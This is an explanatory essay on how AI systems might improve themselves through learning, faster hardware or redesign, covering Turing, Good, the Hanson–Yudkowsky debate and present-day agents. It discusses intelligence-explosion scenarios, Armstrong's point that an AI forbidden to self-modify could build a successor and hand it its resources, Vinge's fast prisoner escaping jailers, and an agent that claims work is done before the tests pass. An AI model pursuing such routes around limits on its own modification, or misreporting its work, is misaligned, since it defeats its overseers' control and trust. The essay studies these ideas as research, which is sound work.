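# Learning, faster hardware and redesign as routes to AI self-improvement: whether they differ in kind, and which could run away

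## The parts of an AI that can be improved

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can become more capable in three ways. It can learn from data, practice or teaching while its design and hardware stay the same. Its owners can run the same system on faster chips, or on more of them. Or someone, possibly the system itself, can redesign it by changing its architecture or the algorithm that trains it. Since the 1950s, researchers have discussed self-improving machines, and they have had very different hopes for learning, hardware and redesign. Much of the interest is in recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one.

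### A present-day agent, part by part

Most systems that people now discuss under this heading are agents built on large language models. A language model continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. By itself it keeps no memory between calls and cannot act. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model together with a harness, the program that runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. Codex and Claude Code, two commercial agents that write software, work this way. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the structure around the model a scaffold.

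A model from the chip maker NVIDIA is a convenient example because *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes its design at length, and the company also released the trained model, data and training recipe. Suppose a programmer has wrapped this model in a scaffold that lets it read and edit files and run commands.

The chips are at the lowest level and do the arithmetic. The architecture is the plan of the network that the chips compute. It specifies how many layers the network has, what each layer does and how they connect. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 108 layers. Some use attention, a mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of the preceding text, and others use a method called Mamba, which needs less computation. Many layers also contain 512 small sub-networks, or "experts", of which only 22 process any given token. The weights are the strengths of the network's connections, and they are not written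 by hand. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion weights, of which about 55 billion are active at a time.

The training algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them in response to errors. Developers do change this algorithm. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese model, used one named Muon for most of the network because it reached good weights faster, and kept an older one, AdamW, for the rest. The algorithm works on the training data. NVIDIA used 20 trillion tokens of text, the first 15 trillion chosen for breadth and the last 5 trillion for quality.

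The other parts lie outside the network. The prompt is the text the model receives when it is used, including its instructions. The memory is whatever the agent has saved from earlier work and can bring back into the prompt. The scaffold is the ordinary program that supplies the tools and memory and sets the order of the steps.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

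In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for this stage, reports a run in which GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights, practised coding tasks on 64 NVIDIA chips. Half the chips generated attempts while the other half updated the weights, in batches of eight attempts at each of eight tasks.

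Inference means running a trained model to get answers. Reasoning models use a good deal of computation on intermediate steps before they answer, but inference doesn't change the weights. An agent that has worked on a codebase all week therefore retains nothing from the experience unless the scaffold saves some of it or the developers train the model again.

Better algorithms can substitute for some extra chips. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training algorithm reaches the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same chips. A model's design can also save computation at inference. In NVIDIA's speed tests, all on its GB200 chips, Nemotron 3 Ultra produced text up to 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1, a model with 754 billion weights, at about equal accuracy. NVIDIA ran the two models on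 different serving software, so the architecture may not account for all of the speedup.

### What changes on each route

The table shows what each route alters directly in an agent of this kind.

| Part | Learning | Hardware improvement | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | no change | faster, or more of them | no change |
| Architecture | no change | no change | new layers, sizes or connections |
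| Training algorithm | no change | no change | new rule for adjusting the weights |
| Training data | new text, tasks or feedback | no change | can stay the same |
| Weights | adjusted | no change | mostly learned afresh if the architecture changes |
| Prompt and memory | new instructions, notes and examples | no change | can stay the same |
| Scaffold | no change | no change | new control logic or a new way of handling memory |

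NVIDIA provides a clean example of learning. Its engineers took a partly trained smaller model of the same family and trained it on another 100 billion tokens, including newly prepared legal texts and questions. The new legal material raised the average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7, with no change to the architecture.

Better hardware does not change the learned or designed parts of an AI. The same weights on a chip twice as fast give the same answers in half the time, and a second set of chips can run a second copy. Laboratories usually also use new chips to train models for longer or to build larger ones, and the chips then raise capability through learning or redesign.

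Redesign can discard most of what a system has already learned. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when the Korean company changed the architecture of its Solar model, it could carry over only 5.69 billion weights into a new network of 250 billion, or about 2 percent. The old model had only about 100 billion weights, and most of those did not fit the new architecture, so Upstage had to train the rest through full pretraining. A new architecture therefore starts with little learned, and its merits show only after training.

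Changes outside the network are easier to make. Ren and colleagues divide an agent into its weights, θ, and its scaffold, Σ, which includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Updating θ is slow, takes a lot of resources and affects everything the model does. Updating Σ is typically faster and easier to undo, and it leaves θ unchanged. Wiedmann and colleagues tested agents on four problems in astronomy and genomics that involved finding and running published specialist models. They varied what the agent was told, how it reasoned, whether the prompt asked it to check its work, how long it had and how large its language model was. Across 432 configurations for each task, the information in the prompt mattered more than either the time limit or the size of the model, even though the largest model had about eleven times as many weights as the smallest. The choice of tasks favours that result,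 because three of the four depend on a specialist model that a general one cannot replace, so instructions for running it help a lot. Still, two agents with identical weights can differ widely in what they get done.

The borders between the routes are less clear than in the table. Saving a note to memory is learning, and rewriting the program that manages the memory is redesign, but a small tool that an agent writes and keeps for later use could count as either. Ren and colleagues treat a skill as a reusable update that can end up as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, a piece of control logic or a change in the weights. On their account, where a skill is stored does not determine what it is.

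### Turing, Dartmouth and Good

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated the work needed to program a machine that could pass for a human in written conversation. At his own rate of work, about sixty programmers might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He preferred to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that the child's mind would need little programming, and compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as it does for a human child. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, puts the teaching at less than 1 percent of the effort of programming the adult mind directly.

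Turing added in parentheses that mechanism and writing are "from our point of view almost synonymous". He did not elaborate, but a natural reading is that a digital computer holds its program and its data in the same memory, as the same sort of symbols, so a teacher who fills the blank sheets is also, in a sense, building the machine. A few pages later, however, he distinguished the two. He asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules never change, and that learning changes less pretentious rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity". He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel.

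Turing gave the other routes a smaller role. He thought computers probably didn't need to be faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells. Redesign was the job of a human experimenter, who would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. The experimenter has an advantage over evolution, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can look for a change that will fix it. The machine took no part in this redesign and made its own progress through education.

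Turing also compared minds to atomic piles. In a pile below a critical size, a disturbance dies away, but in a larger pile it grows. He wrote that most human minds respond to an idea with less than one idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could do that too. In this comparison, ideas multiply without any change to the design of the mind that has them.

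Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) listed self-improvement as the fifth of seven topics for study in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out "activities which may best be described as self-improvement". They mentioned that some schemes for doing this existed but named none, and they did not say whether the machine would be learning or rebuilding itself. They agreed with Turing that the main obstacle was the inability to write programs that made full use of existing machines, rather than the hardware itself.

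The British statistician I. J. Good shifted the emphasis to redesign. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spells out the step that Good left implicit. If people built the first machine, and it is a better designer than people, then it can design a machine better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

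Good saw a role for learning and hardware as well as design. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a large artificial neural network, to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, and to need instruction much as a child does. He also noted in an aside that a science-fiction machine that refuses to design its replacement, for fear of losing its job, could still improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment". But he thought that education would bring the first machine up to ultraintelligence, and that the explosion would come from what that machine then designed.

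Neither expectation had fared well by the time Hall reviewed the record in 2007. Because every attempt had stalled at a disappointingly low level, many researchers had come to speak of a "bootstrap fallacy", the mistaken belief that a program could keep learning and improving itself without limit. The attempts that came closest were AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko could modify its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that it depended heavily on its user to prune the unproductive ones. Hall did not accept that the failures settled the matter, but he did find a gap in the reasoning, since a machine able to build its own equal need not be able to improve without limit.

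### The two questions

People disagree about whether learning, faster hardware and redesign differ in kind, largely because they disagree about whether a change of design can give a system anything that enough learning or enough speed could not. Current usage of the term "self-improvement" does not settle the question. In their history of the field, Ren and colleagues class Turing's child machine as a learning system and deny that it improves itself, because its architecture and learning algorithm stay fixed. Yet their definition of self-improvement in present-day agents includes those that generate their own training data and then have their weights updated by an outside procedure, which may itself stay fixed.

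Good argued only that redesign could feed on itself, with each gain speeding up the next. Chalmers separates this argument from the one for a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design faster chips in ever less time, and holds that either could happen without the other. Present-day agents make the question of which routes could feed on themselves more concrete, because they have more parts for an agent to work on. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) sorts recent self-improving agents by what they rewrite: their own code, the workflow, the set of tools or the weights. The paper's system, Recuris, rewrites only the layer that controls its memory. The underlying model and the procedure that makes the improvements stay fixed.

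## Whether learning differs in kind from redesign

Learning and redesign change different parts of an agent, but that alone does not make them different kinds of improvement. People who call them different in kind have meant at least three things by that, and a change that counts as redesign in one sense often counts as learning in another.

In the plainest sense, learning and redesign differ in which parts of the system they change. Learning changes the weights, the prompt or the memory, while redesign changes the architecture, the training algorithm or the scaffold. Anyone with access to the files can check which of these changed.

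Another sense concerns the learning rule. Let s stand for everything a system has learned so far and x for its next piece of experience. The design then supplies a rule U that turns the old state into a new one:

s(new) = U(s, x)

Ordinary learning changes a system's state s and keeps its learning rule U, while a new training algorithm replaces U. But U takes s as an input, so what a system already knows affects how much it learns from its next experience. Someone who can read learns more in a library than someone who can't, although their brains have the same design. A useful test is therefore whether a change improves how the system learns other things later.

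In the most demanding sense, two routes differ in kind if one can produce results that the other never could, however long it ran. Consider a small network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold b. Suppose it must output yes only when exactly one input is 1. The two yes cases require w₁ > b and w₂ > b, so w₁ + w₂ > 2b. A no when both inputs are 0 requires b ≥ 0, and a no when both are 1 requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ b. These conditions can't all hold, because 2b is at least b when b ≥ 0. The network therefore can't learn the rule from any amount of training data, but redesigning it with a second layer solves the problem.

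Where in a system a change is made mostly helps an engineer estimate the resources it will take. The learning rule matters more for runaway gains, because a system that learns faster as a result of what it has already learned could speed up without anyone changing its design.

### The argument that learning leaves intelligence unchanged

Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, argue that a system can become far more skilled without becoming more intelligent. Their argument has five steps:

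1. Suppose that a single number, S(t), measures how well a system solves problems at time t.
2. People use the word "intelligence" more for the ability to acquire skill than for skill that was there from the start. Intelligence therefore corresponds to S′(t), the rate at which S is rising, and S(t) itself measures something else.
3. The beliefs and skills that a system acquires belong to the object level. The knowledge and procedures by which it acquires them belong to the meta level.
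4. In a general-purpose learning system, the designer builds in most of the meta level, and experience does little to it.
5. Such a system can therefore gain skill without limit while its intelligence stays where it was.

Wang's own program, NARS, learns from experience while its inference rules stay the same. In a dialogue with Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the Singularity Institute, Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, and NARS is designed to reason under those conditions. If it knows that robins are birds and that robins can fly, it infers with low confidence that birds can fly. Further evidence raises its confidence, but never to 1. Two copies of NARS with different experience develop different concepts, beliefs and skills, and one copy may handle the same question differently the second time.

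Wang and colleagues then sort systems by how S changes over time. In a traditional program, S is constant, so S′ is zero. In most machine-learning algorithms, in their view, S approaches an upper bound and S′ shrinks towards zero. NARS and some similar projects aim for an S that rises at a steady rate with no upper bound. In a fourth type, both S and S′ would grow exponentially, but Wang and colleagues don't think anyone can build such a system. At a given moment, any of these systems might solve the most problems. A program with a constant score of 100 outscores a learner that starts at 10 and gains 2 points a day, until the learner catches up on day 45. By their definition, though, the learner is more intelligent from the start.

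IQ tests measure skill, which seems to be a problem for this view. Wang and colleagues reply that IQ compares a person's mental age with their actual age. Because people start life with roughly similar abilities, a higher score at a given age indicates faster learning. AI systems can start from very different levels, so their test scores are little evidence of how fast they learn.

They also doubt that redesign could raise the meta level very far. They hypothesize that intelligence has an upper bound not much above the human level, and that going beyond it would take "a completely different thinking mechanism". They have seen no solid evidence for such a mechanism but admit that they cannot rule one out. They argue that people can adjust their own mental mechanisms only slowly and in limited ways. Evolution did change those mechanisms, but at much greater risk, because a bad change usually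 kills the individual.

Wang and colleagues concede that a system can learn meta-level knowledge. They also accept that the exact boundary between the meta-level and the object level depends on the design, so what one system does by meta-learning may be object-level learning in another. They reject the common idea that recursive self-improvement means editing one's own source code, because whether something is code or data is an implementation choice. Lisp and Prolog programs have long been able to write and modify code, and a program in another language can get the same effects by changing some of its data.

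These concessions make the argument weaker than it first seems. It treats intelligence as the rate of learning in premise 2 and as built-in machinery in premise 4, and these definitions conflict whenever knowledge speeds up learning. If a student learns physics faster after a course in algebra, S′ has risen, and by premise 2 she has become more intelligent, but nothing built-in has changed. Wang and colleagues rule this out for NARS-like systems by assuming that they learn at a steady rate, but whether a fixed design does so has to be tested by experiment.

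Whether a system's improvement looks steady or runaway also depends on the scale used to measure it. If S rises steadily, say S = 2t, then a second score, T = e^S, ranks every system in the same order but grows exponentially, and so does its rate of increase. Wang and colleagues assume that someone can define a suitable S, but they don't explain what would make ten points at the bottom of the scale equal to ten points at the top. Their argument shows that skill differs from the ability to acquire it, but not that learning can increase only skill.

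### Six hard cases

The table applies the three senses to six cases. "Learning" and "redesign" in the second column refer to location alone.

| Case | What changes, by location | Does later learning improve? | Does reach grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student learns algebra | learning | yes, in related subjects | no |
| A model picks up a task from its prompt | learning | only if the prompt includes advice on how to learn | no |
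| Training gives a network its own way of learning | learning | yes | no, the architecture still sets the limit |
| A system writes a better program and runs it | neither, if the system itself stays the same | only if the new program learns or teaches | it can, for the system and program together |
| An agent rewrites its scaffold | redesign | only if the edit affects what the agent retains | yes, if it gains memory or new tools |
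| A laboratory changes only the training data | learning | it can | no |

Before she learned algebra, the student might have looked for three consecutive whole numbers that add up to 72 by trying numbers until some worked. Now she writes 3n + 3 = 72, finds that n is 23, and can do the same for any total. She can also follow a physics textbook that would have meant nothing to her the year before. In the formula above, her s has changed and her U has not, but U(s, x) now gives better results for a wide range of x. Her reach is the same as before, because she got to algebra by learning and a brain like hers could always have learned the physics. The case fits Wang and colleagues' account of where the change took place, but it fits poorly with their proposal to measure intelligence by the rate of learning.

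In-context learning occurs when a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, a prompt might contain several sentences in an invented language with their English translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. The model may work out a rule, such as an ending that marks the past tense, and apply it. The change occurs only in the text and in the activations, the temporary values that the network computes as it reads.

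Even this simple description depends on how one does the accounting. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that one can describe the effect of a prompt as a change in weights. Let a be the values that a layer of weights W would receive without the examples, and a + d the values it receives with them. The layer computes W(a + d). It would compute exactly the same thing from a alone if its weights were W + ΔW, where

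ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

since multiplying ΔW by a gives Wd. On paper, then, a model that has read some examples is equivalent to a model with slightly different weights that has not. The equivalence has a limit, because ΔW depends on a, and a is different for each new token. Training leaves behind a single set of weights for everything that follows, while a prompt has the effect of a new small adjustment each time.

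What the model picks up from a prompt also disappears with the prompt unless the scaffold saves it, but it can help a lot while it lasts. In the tests by Wiedmann and colleagues, the information in the prompt made more difference than the size of the model. A prompt can also change how the agent learns. If it tells the agent to write down the cause of every mistake and read the list before each new attempt, the agent may learn more from the rest of its session. Such an instruction changes the learning rule in plain English, in the part of the system that is easiest to edit.

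In meta-learning, training shapes the way a system learns. There are two loops. In the outer loop, the training algorithm adjusts the weights over many different tasks. In the inner loop, the weights stay fixed and the network learns each new task in its activations as the examples come in. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, explained how the inner loop could work in a simple case. Gradient descent is the standard method of training, and it adjusts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the task is to predict y from x by a rule of the form y = wx. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent of size η on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) gives

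w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new input x is therefore η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx). But this is also what a simple form of attention computes. It compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the stored answers in proportion to the match. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, the new w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6. A network with suitable fixed weights would get the same 6 in the course of reading the examples, with nobody training it. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on problems of this type and found that they behaved much as the formula predicts. It remains unclear whether large language models do anything so tidy with ordinary text.

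Meta-learning can also produce a training algorithm that engineers then use from outside. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, let a population of agents practise in many simulated environments and used their experience to adjust the rule by which the agents learned. The resulting rule did better on a standard set of Atari games than the rules people had designed. This case has features of both learning and redesign, because the process learned from experience and produced a new U for other agents.

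Meta-learning is the hardest case for Wang and colleagues, because in these systems experience produces the meta level that premise 4 attributes to the designer. They could reply that the outer loop still follows a rule that somebody wrote. Turing argued similarly that a learning machine's basic rules never change. But this reply would make redesign count as learning too, because even a program that rewrites every line of its own code follows a rule it never changes, the instruction set of its processor.

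A system that writes a better program and runs it does not fit the table of parts. Suppose an agent that is bad at planning delivery routes writes a route-planning program. Its routes are then good, although its own weights and scaffold are the same as before. Stuart Armstrong's short note *Self-improvement without self-modification* concludes that a ban on self-modification does not stop an AI from improving, because it can build another agent and hand over its resources, or change the process around itself. Whether the change counts as redesign depends on what one includes in "the system". If the program is part of the system, the system has redesigned itself, and if not, it has acquired a tool. A route planner won't help the agent learn anything else, but a program that trains a better successor may produce one that learns faster than the agent did.

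Rewriting the scaffold counts as redesign if changes are classified by where they are made, but learning could achieve many of the same results. An agent that keeps declaring its work finished before the tests have passed might save a note telling itself to run the tests first, or add a line to the scaffold that runs them automatically. The results are the same as long as the agent follows the note, though the line of code is more reliable. Neither change does much for later learning. A change to the scaffold's memory program might, because it affects what the agent keeps from all its future work, and an agent that had no memory can learn more once it has one. Reports on experiments with agents that rewrite themselves are therefore more informative if they include what kind of code changed.

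A laboratory may also keep the architecture, the training algorithm and the chips, and change only the data. Judged by where the change is made, this is purely learning, as with NVIDIA's legal texts. But the new model may learn differently from the old one. If the new data contain many examples of people correcting their mistakes, the model may get better at using corrections in its prompt. The laboratory would then have improved how its model learns without changing its design. The limits of the architecture remain, so the small one-layer network will still fail even with well-chosen examples.

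### Content against architecture

Even if learning can achieve some of what redesign does, most of a system's intelligence might come from just one of them. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, in an exchange later published as a book. Hanson called accumulated knowledge and skill "content". Both men used "architecture" to mean the general design of a thinking system, which covers more than the layers of a network.

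In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), written after he and Yudkowsky had debated in person, Hanson said the central issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general might be. He stipulated that ordinary humans couldn't use these insights because a brain would need restructuring first. The issue is therefore what a mind could reach, at least in practice.

Yudkowsky's best argument for the importance of architecture was the difference between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society, while humans, because of how their brains work, can develop content that lets them outcompete species with millions of years' head start. Hanson answered that the key human advantage was culture. Language let humans pass on insights precisely, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for those insights. Culture brings little benefit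 until it has enough support, then a great deal, so modest differences in the brain could have had enormous consequences. He added that chimpanzees fail even at simple human jobs that seem well within their intelligence, which he attributed to most animals' refusal to take orders.

Hanson's reply shows that a large gap in results does not prove a large gap in design. But the chimpanzee example is still relevant, because no one has taught a chimpanzee to read a textbook, and some difference in the brain had to make language possible.

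Hanson took his best reason from the history of innovation. He argued that most of the value in technology comes from many small improvements, and that insights with a very wide scope are rare. Since intelligence covers almost every mental task, he saw no reason for it to be an exception. According to the research group AI Impacts, he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. He also cited Douglas Lenat, who built Eurisko, by Hanson's account the AI system whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat had concluded from that work that the main obstacle was a lack of content, because the more one knows, the faster one can learn. He later built Cyc, a huge database of facts about the world that people entered by hand.

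If Lenat was right, learning can improve the rate of learning with no change of architecture, and a fixed meta level would not by itself prevent a runaway. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc didn't contain knowledge, since facts are useless without the machinery that connects them to anything. He proposed testing an AI by replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well. Cyc might still be able to count and to check some axioms for consistency, he thought, but it would contain no knowledge about the real world.

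The record since then favours each of them on different points. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) compared their predictions with what happened next. Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, which language models have overtaken at almost everything even though it has grown to some 25 million axioms. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any of the games humans had played over centuries. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero is a narrow tool, and that he had always expected such tools to make quick progress without such content. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game with hidden information, did start from human data.

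For general-purpose systems, the evidence points more towards content. Developers train language models such as GPT-4 on a large share of everything people have written. The same review notes that Google's PaLM 2 report listed 18 authors for work on data, more than for architecture. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements over GPT-3. These points support Hanson, though author counts are weak evidence of what matters most, and a design can be essential even if few people worked on it.

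A more serious objection to awarding the point to Hanson comes from one reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, who argued that Hanson's view called for a lot of custom engineering for different skills and so implied that deep learning could not work at all. The reader thought this was also why Hanson admired Cyc. But the transformer, a single fairly simple architecture, turned out to absorb content about nearly everything. Hanson was right that content would matter enormously, but on this reading he had not expected one general method to collect so much of it. Yudkowsky had expected powerful general methods, but he underestimated how much human content they would need.

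Cyc could do little with the knowledge it had, and an untrained transformer can do nothing because it has only the architecture. If what a system can do depends on something like the product of knowledge and architecture, neither contributes a fixed share. We can still ask which one limits a given system. After Eurisko, Lenat thought it was knowledge. He was probably wrong about the systems of his day, because none of them could have made use of the text used to train today's models.

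### Whether a neural network has code to rewrite

Yudkowsky's further reason for setting redesign apart concerns the learning rule. He granted that humanity improved its own thinking by inventing science, which is knowledge about how to acquire knowledge, but he insisted that this did not rewire anyone's brain. He thought people underrate the algorithms that do their thinking because those algorithms are invisible to them. If an AI is asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, the task looks like any other programming problem. But if the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory, it can install the new one, and its skill as a programmer has then improved the machinery behind that skill.

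The rewriting that Yudkowsky described assumes an AI that can read its own program. A modern network is mostly weights, which nobody wrote. A model that inspected its own weights would find hundreds of billions of numbers, with no labels or comments explaining them. Researchers can interpret only small parts of such networks, and the model would be in roughly the position of a person looking at a scan of his own brain. Such rewriting would then have no real counterpart in deep learning.

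Deep learning still has source code, in the programs people write to define the architecture, collect the data, run the training and operate the finished model. The weights are more like compiled code, the machine-readable output that programmers rarely edit by hand. An AI could improve any of those programs as a human engineer does, and let training set the weights.

This answer is correct, but it describes a slower process than the one Yudkowsky had in mind. His AI could swap one memory algorithm for another and keep its memories. When Upstage changed the architecture of its Solar model, only about 2 percent of the new network's weights came from the old one. An AI that redesigned its own network this way would have to retrain the new version, and it wouldn't know whether the design was any good until it had done some of that training. Strictly speaking, it would have made a successor,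 and the original would be no more capable than before.

Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether a model could edit its weights directly instead of training. Optimists compare the problem to predicting how a protein will fold, which networks have learned to do well. Sceptics answer that the right change to a weight depends on how the network performs on actual data, and that working this out takes about as much computation as training. An agent avoids this difficulty when it edits its scaffold, the code outside the network, because it can read that code line by line and run the new version minutes later. Recuris comes close to Yudkowsky's example, but it rewrites only the layer that controls its memory and leaves the underlying model fixed.

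### What is left of the distinction

The location of a change still matters in practice because it helps to predict how many resources the change will need, how easily someone can undo it and how much earlier learning it will destroy. But location is a poor guide to what the change will achieve, since a note and a line of code can have the same effect.

There is a real difference between changes that improve a system's ability to learn and changes that don't, but it doesn't match the distinction between learning and redesign. Learning algebra and meta-learning both improve later learning without changing the system's design. An architecture that produces equally good answers in less time is a redesign, but it need not make the system better at learning from a given experience. The search for a possible runaway should therefore consider whether each change improves later learning, regardless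 of where the change occurs.

Learning and redesign differ sharply in reach for a small or rigid system, such as the network with one layer. The difference fades once a system can keep unlimited notes, follow instructions without error and work without a time limit, because it can then carry out any program by hand, including a better-designed version of itself. Running that version by hand can still take far longer than running it directly. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, uses about 55 billion weights for each token, so an agent doing the same arithmetic by hand, at one multiplication a second, would need about 1,700 years to produce one token.

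## Whether thinking faster differs in kind from thinking better

An agent that carries out a better program by hand gets the same answers as the program would, but they are useless because each token takes 1,700 years. Speed therefore determines much of what a mind can do in practice. Even so, many writers on self-improvement treat speed and intelligence as separate quantities. If they are right, faster chips alone could let an AI do much more thinking without making it more intelligent.

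### The speed explosion and the intelligence explosion

Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as independent, relying on a stipulation that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. Hutter (2012), responding to Chalmers's article in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources and an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level.

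An example from Chalmers shows how gains in speed and intelligence could combine. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. In calendar time, the first design takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and the total never passes four years. After ten generations, about a day and a half short of four years, the latest machine is 1,024 times as fast as the original and about 2.6 times as intelligent. The same ten steps in intelligence would take twenty years if speed stayed constant, while the speed gains alone would produce the original mind running 1,024 times as fast. Chalmers expects the laws of physics to stop any such series before it reaches infinity.

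He also gives a more realistic example of speed without greater intelligence. Engineers might one day copy a human brain in software, neuron by neuron. Beyond a certain point, making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent, so this method alone does not lead past the human level. But copied researchers running on fast hardware might find another method that does, much sooner than ordinary researchers could.

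Chalmers also stipulates that intelligence is measured by behaviour alone, meaning the outputs a system produces. This conflicts with his first stipulation, which leaves speed out, unless the measure ignores when the outputs arrive. A chess player who finds every winning move an hour after her time has run out loses all her games, so a measure that included the clock would rank her below a mediocre player who moves promptly.

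### Inside and outside a sped-up world

Hutter imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are software, such as scans of human brains, and whose computers keep getting faster. If the extra power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they notice nothing, because their clocks speed up too. They could detect the change only by observing the real world, where everything would seem to slow down. Hutter writes that the people outside would appear slower "but not dumber".

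Outsiders would see the society's inhabitants speed up until they could no longer follow them. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually their equipment would fail to keep up, and they could measure only coarse statistical properties, as physicists do with a gas. Hutter doubts they would still recognize what they saw as intelligence. He adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so a very efficient society might too. In the extreme case, insiders would notice nothing unusual and outsiders would see only noise, so it is unclear who would have witnessed an intelligence explosion.

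The result changes if only one side speeds up. Suppose someone's colleagues take a week to answer each message. She would get more done if they answered at once. To her, their speeding up would seem the same as slowing down herself, and she would have more information for each decision, provided she had time to digest it. If she speeds up and her colleagues don't, she can think longer about each message but receives fewer messages per hour of thought. Hutter expects her decisions to improve, although he suspects a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

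Hutter's slow-motion recordings could also serve as a rough test. If a person can follow a fast mind's work when the recording is slowed to human pace, only the mind's speed was superhuman. Hutter thinks people could follow the whole virtual world this way if intelligence had an upper limit and they were already close to it, but he considers that unlikely.

### Fast dogs, fast people and a slow genius

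The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a similar distinction in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a human-level mind running at very high speed "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than greater speed. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours, but a slow-motion recording would show the dog behaving like any other.

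Weak superhumanity would still be formidable. Vinge thought that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would find a way out within a few years of his own time. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the jailers.

Hall estimated that at a more modest 1,000 times human speed, such a mind would need one second to read and fully understand an average book, ten minutes for a college course, two or three hours to write a well-researched book and about two weeks to match a person's lifetime of intellectual work. Most of these figures come from dividing the human time by 1,000. Ten minutes at that speed is about 167 hours of study, and two weeks is 38 years. But one second is too short for a book, because it gives the reader less than 17 minutes of subjective time. An 80,000-word book takes more than five hours at 250 words a minute, so the fast reader would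 need about 19 seconds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a closer estimate in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted by Milan (2024) in *On the potential of superfast minds*. There, a copied brain running at 10,000 times human speed needs a few seconds for a book and an afternoon for a doctoral thesis.

Hall found it hard to imagine such an intellect without considering it more powerful than a human one, but he tried to separate its speed from any limit on what it could learn. Speed gives a mind more time, and what the mind does with that time depends on whether its thoughts build on one another. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that the main thing separating the eleventh century from the twenty-first was the time needed for discoveries that had to happen in sequence. Nobody could invent the transistor before someone had discovered electricity.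 Over those thousand years, people with much the same brains as their ancestors became able to do what their ancestors would have called magic, while dogs achieved nothing comparable.

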